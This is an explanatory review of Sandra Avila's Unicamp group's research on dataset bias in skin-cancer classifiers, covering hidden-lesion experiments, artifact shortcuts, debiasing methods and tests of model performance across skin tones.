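# Sandra Avila on bias and fairness in medical and vision AI

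## Classifying skin cancer with the lesion hidden

Sandra Avila is a computer scientist at the Institute of Computing of the University of Campinas (Unicamp), Brazil. Her group studies how image classifiers, especially those for skin cancer, learn the wrong things from their training data. She received her doctorate in 2013, jointly from the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) and the Sorbonne in Paris. According to her Unicamp page, she then spent four years there as a postdoctoral researcher, became an assistant professor in 2017 and has been an associate professor since 2025. Her laboratory has worked on melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, since 2014. Avila (2021) reviewed that history for a workshop audience in *7 Years at the Vanguard of Skin Lesion Analysis*. Much of the lab's early work was on making classifiers more accurate. In 2019 her student Alceu Bissoto led a study of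 what that accuracy depended on.

A skin-lesion classifier estimates from a picture whether a mole or other mark is malignant. Most of the research uses dermoscopic images, which are magnified and specially lit, rather than clinical images from an ordinary camera. The classifier is a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. Researchers usually take a network that has already learned to sort everyday photographs and train it on labelled lesion images, a few dozen at a time. After each batch, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the true diagnoses and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the training images, the researchers stop adjusting the numbers and score the network on images they held back.

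This procedure doesn't specify that the lesion is the part that matters, so a model can reduce its error by using any pattern that correlates with the diagnosis. For example, *CAMEO* (2026) explains that clinicians place rulers beside lesions that worry them. In a training set, a ruler is therefore associated with malignancy for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks. A link that holds in the dataset but not reliably in practice is called a spurious correlation. It comes from dataset bias, a systematic difference between a dataset and the world in which people will use the model. Dataset bias can also remove or distort a real clinical sign, so that no model trained on the dataset can learn it.

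The usual score for a classifier is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that this area equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A test set of 20 melanomas and 80 benign moles, for example, has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one melanoma and one mole. A model with an AUC of 71.1% ranks the melanoma higher in about 1,138 of them. A perfect model does so in all 1,600, and random guessing does so in about 800. Because the AUC is based on pairs, a model cannot raise it by calling everything benign, however rare melanoma is.

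### The 2019 experiments

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, used the two collections that most research in the field relied on. The ISIC Archive, a large public collection of images from clinics in several countries, then held a little over 23,000 images. *IMA++* (2025) reports that it now holds more than 1.2 million, over 120,000 of them public and dermoscopic. The Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy (the Atlas) is a teaching collection of about a thousand cases, each with detailed notes and a grade for how hard it is to diagnose. The team took 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive and 872 from the Atlas. Each showed a melanoma, an ordinary mole or a seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth).

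The experiment removes, step by step, everything a dermatologist would use. The team started with the whole image, then painted the lesion black, which hid its colours and inner structure but left its silhouette and the skin around it. Since doctors also judge how regular a lesion's border is, the team next covered the silhouette with a black rectangle. A rectangle that fits the lesion still shows its size, and melanomas tend to be bigger than moles. So in the last version every rectangle measured at least 250 by 250 pixels, enough to cover about 70% of the 299 by 299 image.

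For each version the team trained a fresh network and tested it on pictures altered in the same way. On the ISIC images they did this over ten random splits, with 70% of the pictures for training and 30% for testing. They also trained on all the ISIC images and tested on the Atlas, a harder and more realistic trial because the two collections differ in their statistics. The 2019 paper gives the results as graphs. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, put numbers to them:

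| Version of the image | AUC, trained and tested on ISIC (%) | AUC, trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Lesion blacked out, silhouette left | 77.3 | 72.3 |
| Black box over the silhouette | 77.1 | 71.3 |
| Black box over about 70% of the image | 71.1 | 71.5 |

Blacking out the lesion lowers the score by nine points on ISIC and eleven on the Atlas. Hiding more of the image lowers it surprisingly little further. On ISIC, hiding the border as well lowers the score by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. On the Atlas, all three versions without a lesion score within a point of each other. The network with the 70% box on ISIC keeps nearly three fifths of the whole-image network's advantage over guessing, which would score 50%. The team calls this "shocking." As a check, they also trained and tested a network on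 entirely black pictures. It scored 50%, so the other results did not come from a fault in the scoring.

When the team trained and tested within the Atlas, they also split the results by the Atlas's grades of difficulty. On the hard cases, the network did only moderately well with the whole image, and hiding the lesion made little difference, so it had apparently not been using the lesion's clinical patterns. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the networks relied on patterns that came from how people took the pictures, and named dark corners, ink, gel bubbles, rulers and hair as candidates. They considered that the uncovered margins might hold real medical information, but thought it unlikely because none of the features scored by the standard diagnostic checklists were still visible.

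The second experiment added information about the structures dermatologists look for inside a lesion. Part of the ISIC Archive comes with maps of five of them: pigment network, negative network, streaks, globules and milia-like cysts. The team trained one network on greyscale versions of the maps alone, another on pictures that kept only the pixels inside the mapped structures, and a third on ordinary images with the map attached as an extra layer. None beat the network trained on ordinary images alone. The first two did worse even than networks trained on bare skin with the lesion hidden.

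Bissoto and colleagues took this as a sign that the dataset had destroyed correlations that exist in real patients. The evidence for this is weaker than for the occlusion result, because the lack of improvement has other possible explanations. The maps may add nothing because they mark structures already visible in the image, and a network can extract what it needs from the pixels. The maps may also be poor. Bissoto and colleagues note that ISIC's annotations are less detailed than those of the Atlas, which record, for instance, whether a pigment network is typical or atypical.

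### How much the hidden-lesion scores prove

When they presented the study at a workshop, Bissoto and colleagues compared their 71% with the 67% that 157 dermatologists had scored on ISIC images. The comparison is loose. The 67% comes from *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2019), which used a questionnaire with 100 dermoscopic images, 20 of melanomas and 80 of moles. These were not the images the networks were tested on, and they included no seborrheic keratoses. More than half of the respondents were junior physicians still in training.

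The doctors also answered a different kind of question, choosing for each picture between a biopsy (or other treatment) and reassuring the patient. They picked out 74.1% of the melanomas and correctly left alone 60.0% of the moles, and the 67% is the average of those two figures. A network gets credit for ranking one suspicious lesion above another, which a doctor limited to yes or no cannot show. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of pictures. On a companion set of clinical images, 145 dermatologists scored 76.9%, and Brinker and colleagues attributed the gap largely to which moles and melanomas the sets happened to contain. So the hidden-lesion study does not show that a network that can't see the lesion outperforms a doctor who can. Its finding is that the network scored 71% where chance would give 50%, which does not depend on the doctors' results.

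But 50% is also the wrong baseline, because the boxes left in some of the information about size and position that they were meant to remove. The team used a larger box when a lesion didn't fit inside the 250-pixel square, so a larger box meant an unusually large lesion. They also centred each box on its lesion. If the lesion was near an edge, part of the box fell outside the frame and a wider strip of skin showed on the other side.

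Bissoto, Valle and Avila designed a control in the 2020 paper to measure the influence of the background, but it also helps to measure this leak. They replaced everything outside the lesion, in both training and test images, with the pixel-by-pixel average of all the training images, then repeated the four versions. With the background replaced, the ISIC score fell from 71.1% to 59.8% for the 70% box and from 77.1% to 67.0% for the tighter box.

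In those last pictures, the background is always the same and a black box covers the lesion, so only the size and position of the box vary. The AUC of 59.8% is therefore roughly what a model can achieve from the box alone, equivalent to ranking about 957 of the 1,600 pairs in the earlier example correctly. That is a fairer baseline for the 2019 result. It leaves about 11 points for the visible background to explain instead of 21, so the background effect is real but about half as large as it first looked. This is only an estimate, because AUC points don't add up as neatly as the subtraction suggests.

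The leak seems to be larger on the Atlas, where the same control lowered the 70%-box score from 71.5% to 64.1%, so the box alone accounts for well over half of the margin above guessing. This matters because the 2019 paper took the effect's survival from one collection to the other as a sign that both share the same bias, and lesion size would also carry over. Lesion size is a legitimate clinical sign, but an unreliable one in these photographs because, as the 2020 paper points out, no rule keeps the magnification constant. The 2020 paper also sorted pictures by similarity, as measured by networks trained with black boxes, and lesions of similar size and position came out together.

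The control cannot show what the background contributes, because replacing the background with an average image removes the patient's skin along with the rulers and ink. In a 2020 *Nature Medicine* paper that cites the 2019 study, Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues objected that a network's attention to the background is not necessarily a mistake. Their example was actinic keratosis, a growth caused by chronic sun damage, which means that the skin around it is always sun-damaged too. They noticed that their own network used the surroundings more for this diagnosis than for others. After they taught medical students to do the same, the students' share of correct answers on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

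That is good evidence that surrounding skin can be informative. It does not directly explain the 2019 scores, because those images included no actinic keratoses, though sun damage might also help to separate melanomas from moles. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) lists redness and the pigmentation around a lesion among the cues that may be lost when the background is removed. Bissoto, Valle and Avila allowed for this possibility and wanted a way to isolate the bias without discarding the skin.

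### From hidden lesions to ordinary classifiers

A bigger difference between the experiment and clinical use is that the networks that scored 71% were trained with the lesion hidden. A classifier in actual use receives the whole picture, and it may rely on the background far less when it can also use the lesion. There is a hint of this in the 2020 control, where averaging out the background lowered the ISIC score from 86.3% to 81.5% for networks that had the full lesion. The background helped these networks, but much less than it helped those trained with the lesion hidden.

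Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, pointed to this limit of the 2019 design and to the lack of any test of whether clinicians could diagnose the altered pictures. They addressed both with chest X-rays. Networks trained on complete X-rays did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs, for all five conditions studied. A radiology resident who looked at images without the lungs found 2 of the 35 cases of disease, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. One resident is a small sample, but the contrast with the networks is large. Unlike the skin networks, those trained on X-rays without lungs dropped to between 51% and 63% on images from another collection, as one would expect from cues peculiar to a single dataset.

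Sourget and colleagues also ran the test on photographs of the eye, where glaucoma shows in the optic disc. With the disc hidden, networks scored 58% or 44% depending on the shape of the mask, close to guessing. So the rest of the image does not always contain a usable signal, and the skin and chest results reflect something about those particular collections. When they enlarged the masks on the glaucoma images only, the score of a network trained without the disc went up. A network can therefore use the size of a mask to infer the diagnosis, just as it could use the size of a box in the skin pictures.

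Heat maps of the regions that influenced a decision are not dependable enough to show whether a skin-lesion classifier that receives the whole image relies on the lesion. Donde (2026), in *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification*, applied three heat-map methods to the same network and the same 40 pictures. One method put the network's focus off the lesion in 17 pictures, another in 11 and the third in 4.

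Changing the image and observing how the output changes is more convincing. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) did this with models that handle both text and images, a newer kind of system than the networks of 2019. The study found that the models used blue and purple skin markings, which dermatologists often draw on lesions they intend to biopsy, as a shortcut to predicting malignancy. To confirm this, the researchers drew such markings onto artificial images of plain skin. Bissoto, Valle and Avila included this kind of ink among the seven artifacts they labelled by hand in 2020, while looking for the source of the background signal and a way to remove it.

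## Attempts to remove the bias

If artifacts revealed the diagnosis in the hidden-lesion experiment, they should be more common in pictures of one diagnosis than of the other. To check this, Bissoto and colleagues in 2020 recorded by hand whether each of the same ISIC and Atlas images contained any of seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. The correlations with malignancy were modest. In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) later reported correlations for a larger set of ISIC images, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlations were 0.14 for rulers, 0.12 for dark corners, 0.02 for ink and −0.14 for patches, which were slightly more common beside benign lesions.

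The 2020 paper offers two explanations for how such weak correlations could produce such high scores. The network may combine many weak cues until together they predict the diagnosis fairly well. Or it may rely on cues that people cannot see, such as small differences between cameras or between clinics' procedures. The team thought the second explanation more likely, though both could be true. If the second is right, labelling artifacts can solve only part of the problem, because annotators would miss these cues.

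Measuring whether a remedy works is also hard. An ordinary test set contains the same spurious correlations as the training set, so a network that stops using them scores lower. The team therefore built trap sets, which split the images so that artifacts correlate with one diagnosis in training and the opposite one in testing. In the strongest version from the 2022 paper, the correlation between dark corners and malignancy is 0.36 in the training images and −0.44 in the test images. For rulers it is 0.35 and −0.34. A network that has learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer will tend to rate benign lesions with rulers as more likely to be malignant than melanomas without them, and can score below 50%, worse than guessing. The reversal is incomplete, since patches correlate with benign lesions in both sets and the correlation for gel bubbles hardly changes. Trap sets are stress tests, and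 their scores do not estimate how a model would perform in a clinic.

### Making the network forget

The team first tried to remove the bias with Learning Not to Learn, a method that other researchers had published the year before. The network's early layers turn an image into features. One classifier uses those features to make the diagnosis, and seven others each use them to detect a different artifact.

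The team first trained the early layers and the diagnosis classifier alone, then trained all the parts together. Normally, each classifier's error yields a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the early layers so that the error shrinks. Learning Not to Learn reverses the gradient from the artifact classifiers, and the team multiplied it by 0.3. The early layers therefore change so as to reduce

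$$L_{\text{diagnosis}} - 0.3\,L_{\text{artifacts}}$$

where each *L* is a measure of error. The artifact classifiers meanwhile keep trying to reduce their own error. As they get better at finding traces of a ruler, the early layers change in ways that erase those traces. If this works, the diagnosis classifier cannot use the ruler, because the features no longer contain it.

The clearest comparison uses ResNet18, a fairly small network, trained on the trap set. The third row is the average-background control from the previous section.

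| ResNet18 | Trap test, AUC (%) | Atlas, dermoscopic (%) | Atlas, clinical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 51.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 |
| Average background | 62.4 | 70.5 | not reported |

The method raised the network's score on the trap test from below chance to about chance. Simply averaging out the background did much better on this test, but lowered the score on the Atlas. The method's gain on the Atlas's dermoscopic images is more encouraging. The 2.4-point gain on the clinical images is no larger than the variation between the five data splits.

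The paper gives more emphasis to a larger clinical gain, from 63.4% to 70.1%, but the lower score comes from Inceptionv4 without the method and the higher one from the much deeper ResNet152 with it. Without a score for an unchanged ResNet152, readers can't separate the effect of the method from that of the architecture. The team also tried more training data, larger artifact classifiers and applying the method deeper in the network, but none of these helped. They concluded that debiasing methods were not ready for skin-lesion models.

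### Training on the worst group

In 2022 the group, now working with Catarina Barata of the Instituto Superior Técnico in Portugal, switched from making the network unlearn artifacts to training it to do well on the images where artifacts mislead it. They grouped the ISIC 2019 images by diagnosis and by which of seven artifacts were present. With two diagnoses, that gives 2⁷ × 2 = 256 possible groups, of which just over 90 contained any training images. The artifact labels came from classifiers trained on the 2020 annotations, so some will be wrong.

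Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, where the loss measures how wrong the network's output is. The method the team used, GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{e}\;\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i\in e}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *e* for a group, *n*ₑ for the number of images in it, and ℓ for the loss on image *xᵢ* with diagnosis *yᵢ*.

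Suppose the training set has 900 melanoma images with rulers and 100 without, and the average loss is 0.1 on the first group and 1.0 on the second. The overall average is only 0.19, but the worst group's loss is 1.0. Suppose a change to the network would raise the first group's loss to 0.2 and lower the second's to 0.5. The overall average would rise to 0.23, so ordinary training would avoid this change. GroupDRO would favour it because the worst group's loss would fall by half.

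The second part of the 2022 method, NoiseCrop, changes the test images without changing the training. It needs a segmentation, an outline of the lesion from a person or another network. The program simplifies the outline to a convex shape, fills everything outside it with random coloured noise, and enlarges the lesion to fill the frame. This removes any artifacts outside the lesion, along with the surrounding skin and the lesion's apparent size.

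Bissoto, in *Avaliação e mitigação de vieses em análise de lesões de pele*, his doctoral thesis, reports that models which commonly passed 90% on random splits fell to 58% on the hardest trap set. The two remedies recovered part of that loss:

| Training | Trap test, original images (AUC, %) | Trap test, NoiseCrop images (AUC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58 | over 72 |
| GroupDRO | 68 | 74 |

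NoiseCrop alone helped more than GroupDRO alone. Once NoiseCrop had removed the background, adding GroupDRO gained only about two points, which suggests that much of GroupDRO's benefit came from making the network rely less on the background.

The ordinary network's gain of 14 points is the most informative result, because nobody had changed how it was trained. It must have learned useful features of the lesion as well as the artifacts, and relied on the artifacts when they were present. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) found the same in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, when they added coloured squares to the images. Networks learned to use the squares even when these matched the diagnosis only slightly more often than chance. Once the squares were removed, though, even heavily biased networks classified almost as well as unbiased ones.

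### Outside datasets

The team then ran out-of-distribution tests on four image sets: PH2 (200 dermoscopic images), the Atlas's dermoscopic and clinical images, and PAD-UFES-20 (531 smartphone photographs). GroupDRO alone helped on PH2 at every level of training bias. It helped on the Atlas's clinical images only when the training bias was high, and it did not help on the Atlas's dermoscopic images. Adding NoiseCrop consistently helped on PAD-UFES-20 but lowered the scores on the other three sets.

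Bissoto and colleagues argue that the models had learned to avoid particular artifacts rather than to rely on clinical features. Like the ISIC training images, PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink marks, while the Atlas has few dark corners and a different style of ruler. This explanation fits GroupDRO, which only protects against patterns used to define the groups. A network can still exploit an unfamiliar ruler or an unlabelled cue. But the four sets also differ in cameras, patients and diagnoses, so the match between shared artifacts and better scores could be a coincidence.

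The team considered two explanations for why NoiseCrop lowered most of the outside scores. They found it more plausible that the other models' scores were too high, because those models could still use weak cues in the background. The other explanation was that the noise might be unfamiliar to a network trained on normal pictures, which they thought unlikely because NoiseCrop had worked so well on ISIC. That argument is not strong, because the background in a trap set is misleading, so removing it can bring a large gain even if the noise does some harm.

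A year later, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) themselves listed the unfamiliar noise and the loss of informative skin as drawbacks of NoiseCrop in *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*. In their alternative, a person marks points on the lesion and on the artifacts, and the program switches off the 90% of the network's final features that least favour the lesion. This method scored 75.0% on the hardest trap test, against 72.7% for NoiseCrop. The paper reports results only for ISIC images, so it does not show whether the method helps on outside datasets. In *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, a talk to other researchers, Bissoto (2024) said that robustness to artifacts had not made the models more robust in general.

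Avila and other colleagues met a similar limit in their work on social bias. *FairPIVARA* (Moreira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) studied CLIP, a model that represents pictures and words as lists of numbers so that matching ones lie close together, and CAPIVARA, a version adapted to Portuguese. The team measured whether pictures of a group, such as Muslims, lay closer to pleasant or to unpleasant words. They then deleted 54 numbers from each picture's list, about a tenth of the total, choosing those whose removal best evened out the score. From the words' lists they deleted 54 numbers at random. Differences between pairs of groups shrank by 93% on average in CLIP and 98% in CAPIVARA, while average accuracy across 20 image-classification datasets fell by about a point. When the team instead deleted the same numbers from pictures and words, many differences remained large. The gap between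 Christians and Jews, for example, fell only from 1.71 to 1.27. Much of the larger reduction may therefore come from random deletion misaligning the lists for pictures and words. Bias also remained for words that the team had not used to choose the deletions, and "terrorist" still ranked among the closest to pictures of Arabs and Muslims.

### Artifacts in newer models

Artifacts are still common in training data. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) checked the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019 and found dark corners in 36%, rulers in 14% and ink in 2%. These counts do not show whether a model uses the artifacts.

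*S²COPE* (2026) describes a direct test with coloured patches, which are associated with benign lesions in the ISIC images. The researchers pasted a patch onto malignant images that their classifier had diagnosed correctly, and it then misclassified 74.9% of them. They filtered images with artifacts out of the training data and retrained the classifier, which reduced the figure to 59.9%. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the filter missed about one in six images with artifacts, or because the pasted patch disturbed the image in other ways. Still, the classifier was built on a large pretrained image-and-text model, so using a newer model of this kind does not by itself remove the bias.

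*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, another paper from 2026, reports that an ISIC model was right on 87.5% of images with patches and 61.5% of images without. Some of that gap may arise because the patches occur with benign lesions, which the model might find easier anyway. Further training on 20 images with the patches painted out narrowed the gap from 26 points to 11.5, but accuracy fell to 64.5% on images with patches and 53.0% on images without.

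How strongly a network relies on an artifact depends on how often the artifact appears with the diagnosis. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) added an artificial microscope lens to different shares of the melanoma images, from 0% to 90%, and trained a network on each version. By their measure, the lens's relative importance in the network's final output rose from about zero to 43%. They also found that the linear probe, a common auditing tool, attributed up to 12% of the importance to the lens in a network trained without it. Some reports of artifact reliance may therefore be false positives.

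Which diagnosis a shortcut favours also depends on the dataset. The previous section described image-and-text models that treated ink as a sign of malignancy. In his 2024 talk, Bissoto cited a case where ink made cancers harder to recognise. In the 2019 ISIC challenge, an international competition, models recognised 70% of melanomas on average but only 53% of those with pen marks. In the training images, pen marks were more common around two other diagnoses, actinic keratosis and basal cell carcinoma.

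Together, the 2026 experiments are good evidence that recent research models still learn artifacts from public skin images. They did not test products that clinics use or the largest commercial image-and-text models. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, for instance, used a small open model, OpenFlamingo-3B, because its method requires access to a model's internal calculations.

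### Segmentation and skin colour

NoiseCrop also depends on a segmentation program to find the lesion. The outline doesn't have to be exact, but if it leaves out part of a melanoma, NoiseCrop replaces that part with noise. If segmentation worked less well on dark skin, NoiseCrop would introduce a new bias related to skin tone.

In *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026), Paxton, Kapo and colleagues tested three segmentation models on two public dermoscopic collections. They estimated skin colour from the lightness and yellowness of each pixel. Overall skin tone had little relation to segmentation quality, with correlations below 0.2 on most measures. Contrast between the lesion and the surrounding skin correlated more strongly, at about 0.65 with the share of pixels labelled correctly and 0.24 to 0.30 with the overlap between the predicted and true outlines.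 Overlap is the more relevant measure for NoiseCrop, because a picture that is mostly skin can have a high share of correct pixels even when the outline is poor.

This result is reassuring only for light skin. Most of the images came from people with the two lightest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its reaction to sun. Paxton and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about darker skin.

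*Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) reports that segmentation of psoriasis, an inflammatory disease, is markedly worse on darker skin. A segmentation model gives each pixel a score, and a threshold determines which pixels count as diseased. Choosing a separate threshold for each skin type improved overlap in the darkest group by up to 31%, so the models had detected some of the disease there but scored it too low. This adds to the concern about NoiseCrop, but psoriasis looks very different from a mole, so the size of the problem may differ. Low contrast could plausibly cause errors on moles and melanomas on dark skin, but the public dermoscopic collections contain too few images of these to show how often NoiseCrop would cut away part of the lesion.

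## Testing the models on lesions common in black patients

Most public skin-lesion datasets have few images of dark skin and do not record skin tone. This was an obstacle for Luana Barros, a Unicamp undergraduate who wanted to know how well the group's classifiers worked for black patients. When she and Avila began her final-year project, they found no dataset with information on patients' race, according to their report, *Análise de Modelos Baseados em Redes Neurais Profundas para Lesões de Pele* (Barros and Avila, 2022). They therefore selected images by body part, because melanoma in black patients often appears on the palms, soles or nails, known as acral sites, and several datasets record where a lesion was. *Assessing the Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks-Based Models for Black Skin Lesions* (Barros, Chaves and Avila, 2023) extended the project and added more tests by skin tone.

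### How common melanoma is in black patients

In the 2023 abstract, Barros and colleagues write that melanoma "is more common in black people". Read literally, this is wrong, and in the 2022 report Barros and Avila themselves put melanoma at about 20 times more common in white people. Acral melanomas do make up a larger share of melanomas in black patients. In the dermatology review *Acral Melanoma in Skin of Color*, Nadelmann, Singh and colleagues (2025) report that acral melanoma is about equally common in people of Asian, Hispanic, African and European origin. Dark pigment protects against the melanomas that ultraviolet light causes, so acral ones make up more of the few that occur.

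In the United States, acral melanomas are 33–36% of melanomas in black patients and 1% in non-Hispanic white patients, according to *Clinical Characteristics and Special Considerations in the Management of Rare Melanoma Subtypes*. Culp and Lunsford (2019), in *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans*, counted 1.0 melanoma a year per 100,000 non-Hispanic black people. If the white rate is 20 times that, the acral rates are close despite the different shares, at roughly 0.3 per 100,000 black people and 0.2 per 100,000 white people.

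The disease is rare in black patients but often fatal. Culp and Lunsford found a five-year relative survival of 66.2% and noted that diagnosis often comes late. Barros and Avila add that dermatologists often neglect the feet during examinations and that patients mistake acral melanomas for fungal infections or injuries.

### The acral dataset

Barros and Avila looked through 17 datasets and kept three that had images from acral sites. In the ISIC Archive, 773 images showed palms or soles. Removing carcinomas and unknown diagnoses left 400, and removing images used to train the models left 149. The Atlas supplied 62 lesions, each with a dermoscopic and a clinical image. PAD-UFES-20, a smartphone collection from the Federal University of Espírito Santo (UFES), supplied 98 images. Three online atlases added another 54, but Barros and Avila considered their labels less reliable and did not score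 the models on them.

They tested six networks that Levy Chaves and colleagues had already trained on ISIC 2019. All used the ResNet-50 architecture but differed in their training before the lesion images. One, called Supervised, had learned from labelled everyday photographs. The other five (BYOL, InfoMin, MoCo, SimCLR and SwAV) were self-supervised, which means that a network first learns from unlabelled pictures by solving a task such as working out how far a picture has been rotated. It is then trained on labelled lesion images as usual.

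The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas a model finds and the share of benign lesions it recognises as benign. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over the six models, from the 2022 report.

| Acral images | Images | Melanomas | Balanced accuracy (%) | Melanomas found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, dermoscopic | 149 | 72 | 87.6 | 81.3 |
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 62 | 3 | 63.3 | 33.3 |
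| Atlas, clinical | 62 | 3 | 56.8 | 16.6 |
| PAD-UFES-20, clinical | 98 | 2 | 91.1 | 100 |

Only the ISIC row has enough melanomas to be informative, and the models did fairly well on it. They had scored only a few points higher, above 90%, on other parts of the body, though Barros and Avila call the ISIC result much worse.

With only three melanomas from the Atlas, finding one more raises balanced accuracy by 17 points. Doctors had graded two of the three as hard to diagnose, and no model found either, so the low scores may reflect the difficulty of the lesions rather than their location. On PAD-UFES-20, every model found both melanomas, but only about one in nine of the lesions they flagged was a melanoma. With only two melanomas to find, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 16% to 100%.

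The acral images also provide little evidence about black skin. Palms and soles have less pigment than the rest of the body, and acral melanoma occurs in people of every colour. Both PAD-UFES-20 melanomas came from people with the lightest skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. None of the 98 images was labelled V or VI, the two darkest types, and 54 had no label. Some may not be acral in the intended sense, because Barros and Avila selected them using the terms "hand" and "foot" rather than "palm" and "sole". The benign lesions include actinic keratoses, which are more likely on the sun-exposed back of the hand than on the palm.

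Even among acral melanomas, appearance can vary with skin colour. Garcia, Gontijo and Bittencourt (2024), in *Plantar acral melanoma*, studied 48 cases from 15 years at one Brazilian centre. Melanomas without visible pigment made up 20% of cases in lighter-skinned patients and 7.7% in the others. The sample is small, but a model that works on acral melanomas in white patients may not work as well in black patients.

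### Direct tests by skin tone

During the project, other researchers released Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), which allowed a more direct test. It contains 656 clinical images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. Dermatologists assessed each patient's Fitzpatrick type in person, and the three skin-tone groups are of similar size. The models could only separate melanoma from benign lesions, so Barros and Avila removed the other cancers. That left 21 melanomas, seven in each group.

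For the 2023 paper, Barros and colleagues repeated this test with slightly fewer benign images and added Fitzpatrick 17k, a much larger set of clinical images. The last column below shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares in the two columns before it.

| Dataset and Fitzpatrick type | Melanomas | Balanced accuracy (%) | Melanomas found (%) | Benign lesions recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
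| DDI, I–II | 7 | 58.3 | 21.5 | 95 |
| DDI, III–IV | 7 | 46.1 | 0.0 | 92 |
| DDI, V–VI | 7 | 55.0 | 28.6 | 81 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k, I–II | 331 | 61.0 | 31.6 | 90 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k, III–IV | 168 | 58.8 | 30.2 | 87 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k, V–VI | 47 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 72 |

The models did badly on every skin tone. In both datasets they flagged more lesions on the darkest skin, so they found a larger share of the melanomas there but also raised more false alarms. These effects largely cancel out in balanced accuracy. The Fitzpatrick 17k result is more reliable than the DDI one, because a single melanoma in DDI changes the share found by 14 points, so the differences between its groups mean little. Barros and colleagues also tested a larger selection from PAD-UFES-20, but it had no melanomas and only six benign lesions from skin types V and VI.

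Barros and colleagues conclude that the models "only perform well on lesions in white skin on common regions affected". The direct tests do not support the part about skin colour, since the models also failed on white skin. The contrast comes from comparing these scores with the much higher ones on ISIC, whose images are dermoscopic, like the training images. DDI and Fitzpatrick 17k contain ordinary clinical photographs, and that difference alone could explain much of the drop. The tests do show that these six models were unfit for diagnosing melanoma from such photographs in black patients or anyone else.

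The Fitzpatrick scale also adds uncertainty. It grades sensitivity to sunlight rather than skin colour, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns, and it distinguishes poorly between darker tones. In Fitzpatrick 17k, the types are also estimates from photographs. The types don't match racial categories neatly either. Brazil's statistics agency defines the black population as people who describe themselves as brown or black, and the review *Dermatology in black skin* assigns black people to types IV to VI. By the review's definition, the middle DDI group, in which no model detected a melanoma, includes some black patients.

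### Newer comparisons of light and dark skin

In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) used the same type of image for training and testing. They trained five networks on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 dermoscopic images from Austria and Australia, and tested them on 165 dermoscopic images from Bogotá. Of these, 107 came from people with skin types I to III and 58 from people with types IV to VI.

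Morales-Forero and colleagues' most striking result is for ResNet50's precision, the share of lesions flagged as malignant that really are malignant. It was 89.7% on lighter skin and 48.4% on darker skin. Low precision means many false alarms, although they interpret it as a sign that the network misses cancers. Precision also depends on the proportion of cancers in the test set. The reported rates imply that 79 of the 107 lesions on lighter skin were malignant, against 19 of the 58 on darker skin. If the darker group had had the same proportion of cancers as the lighter one, with the network's error rates unchanged, precision there would have been about 84%, so most of the gap comes from the different proportions of cancers in the two groups.

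Measures that do not depend on this proportion show a smaller and less certain difference. ResNet50 found 88.6% of the cancers on lighter skin and 78.9% of those on darker skin, with AUCs of 87.7% and 77.6%. All five networks had a lower AUC on darker skin, but none of those differences was statistically significant. With only 19 cancers in the darker group, the study could easily have missed a real gap.

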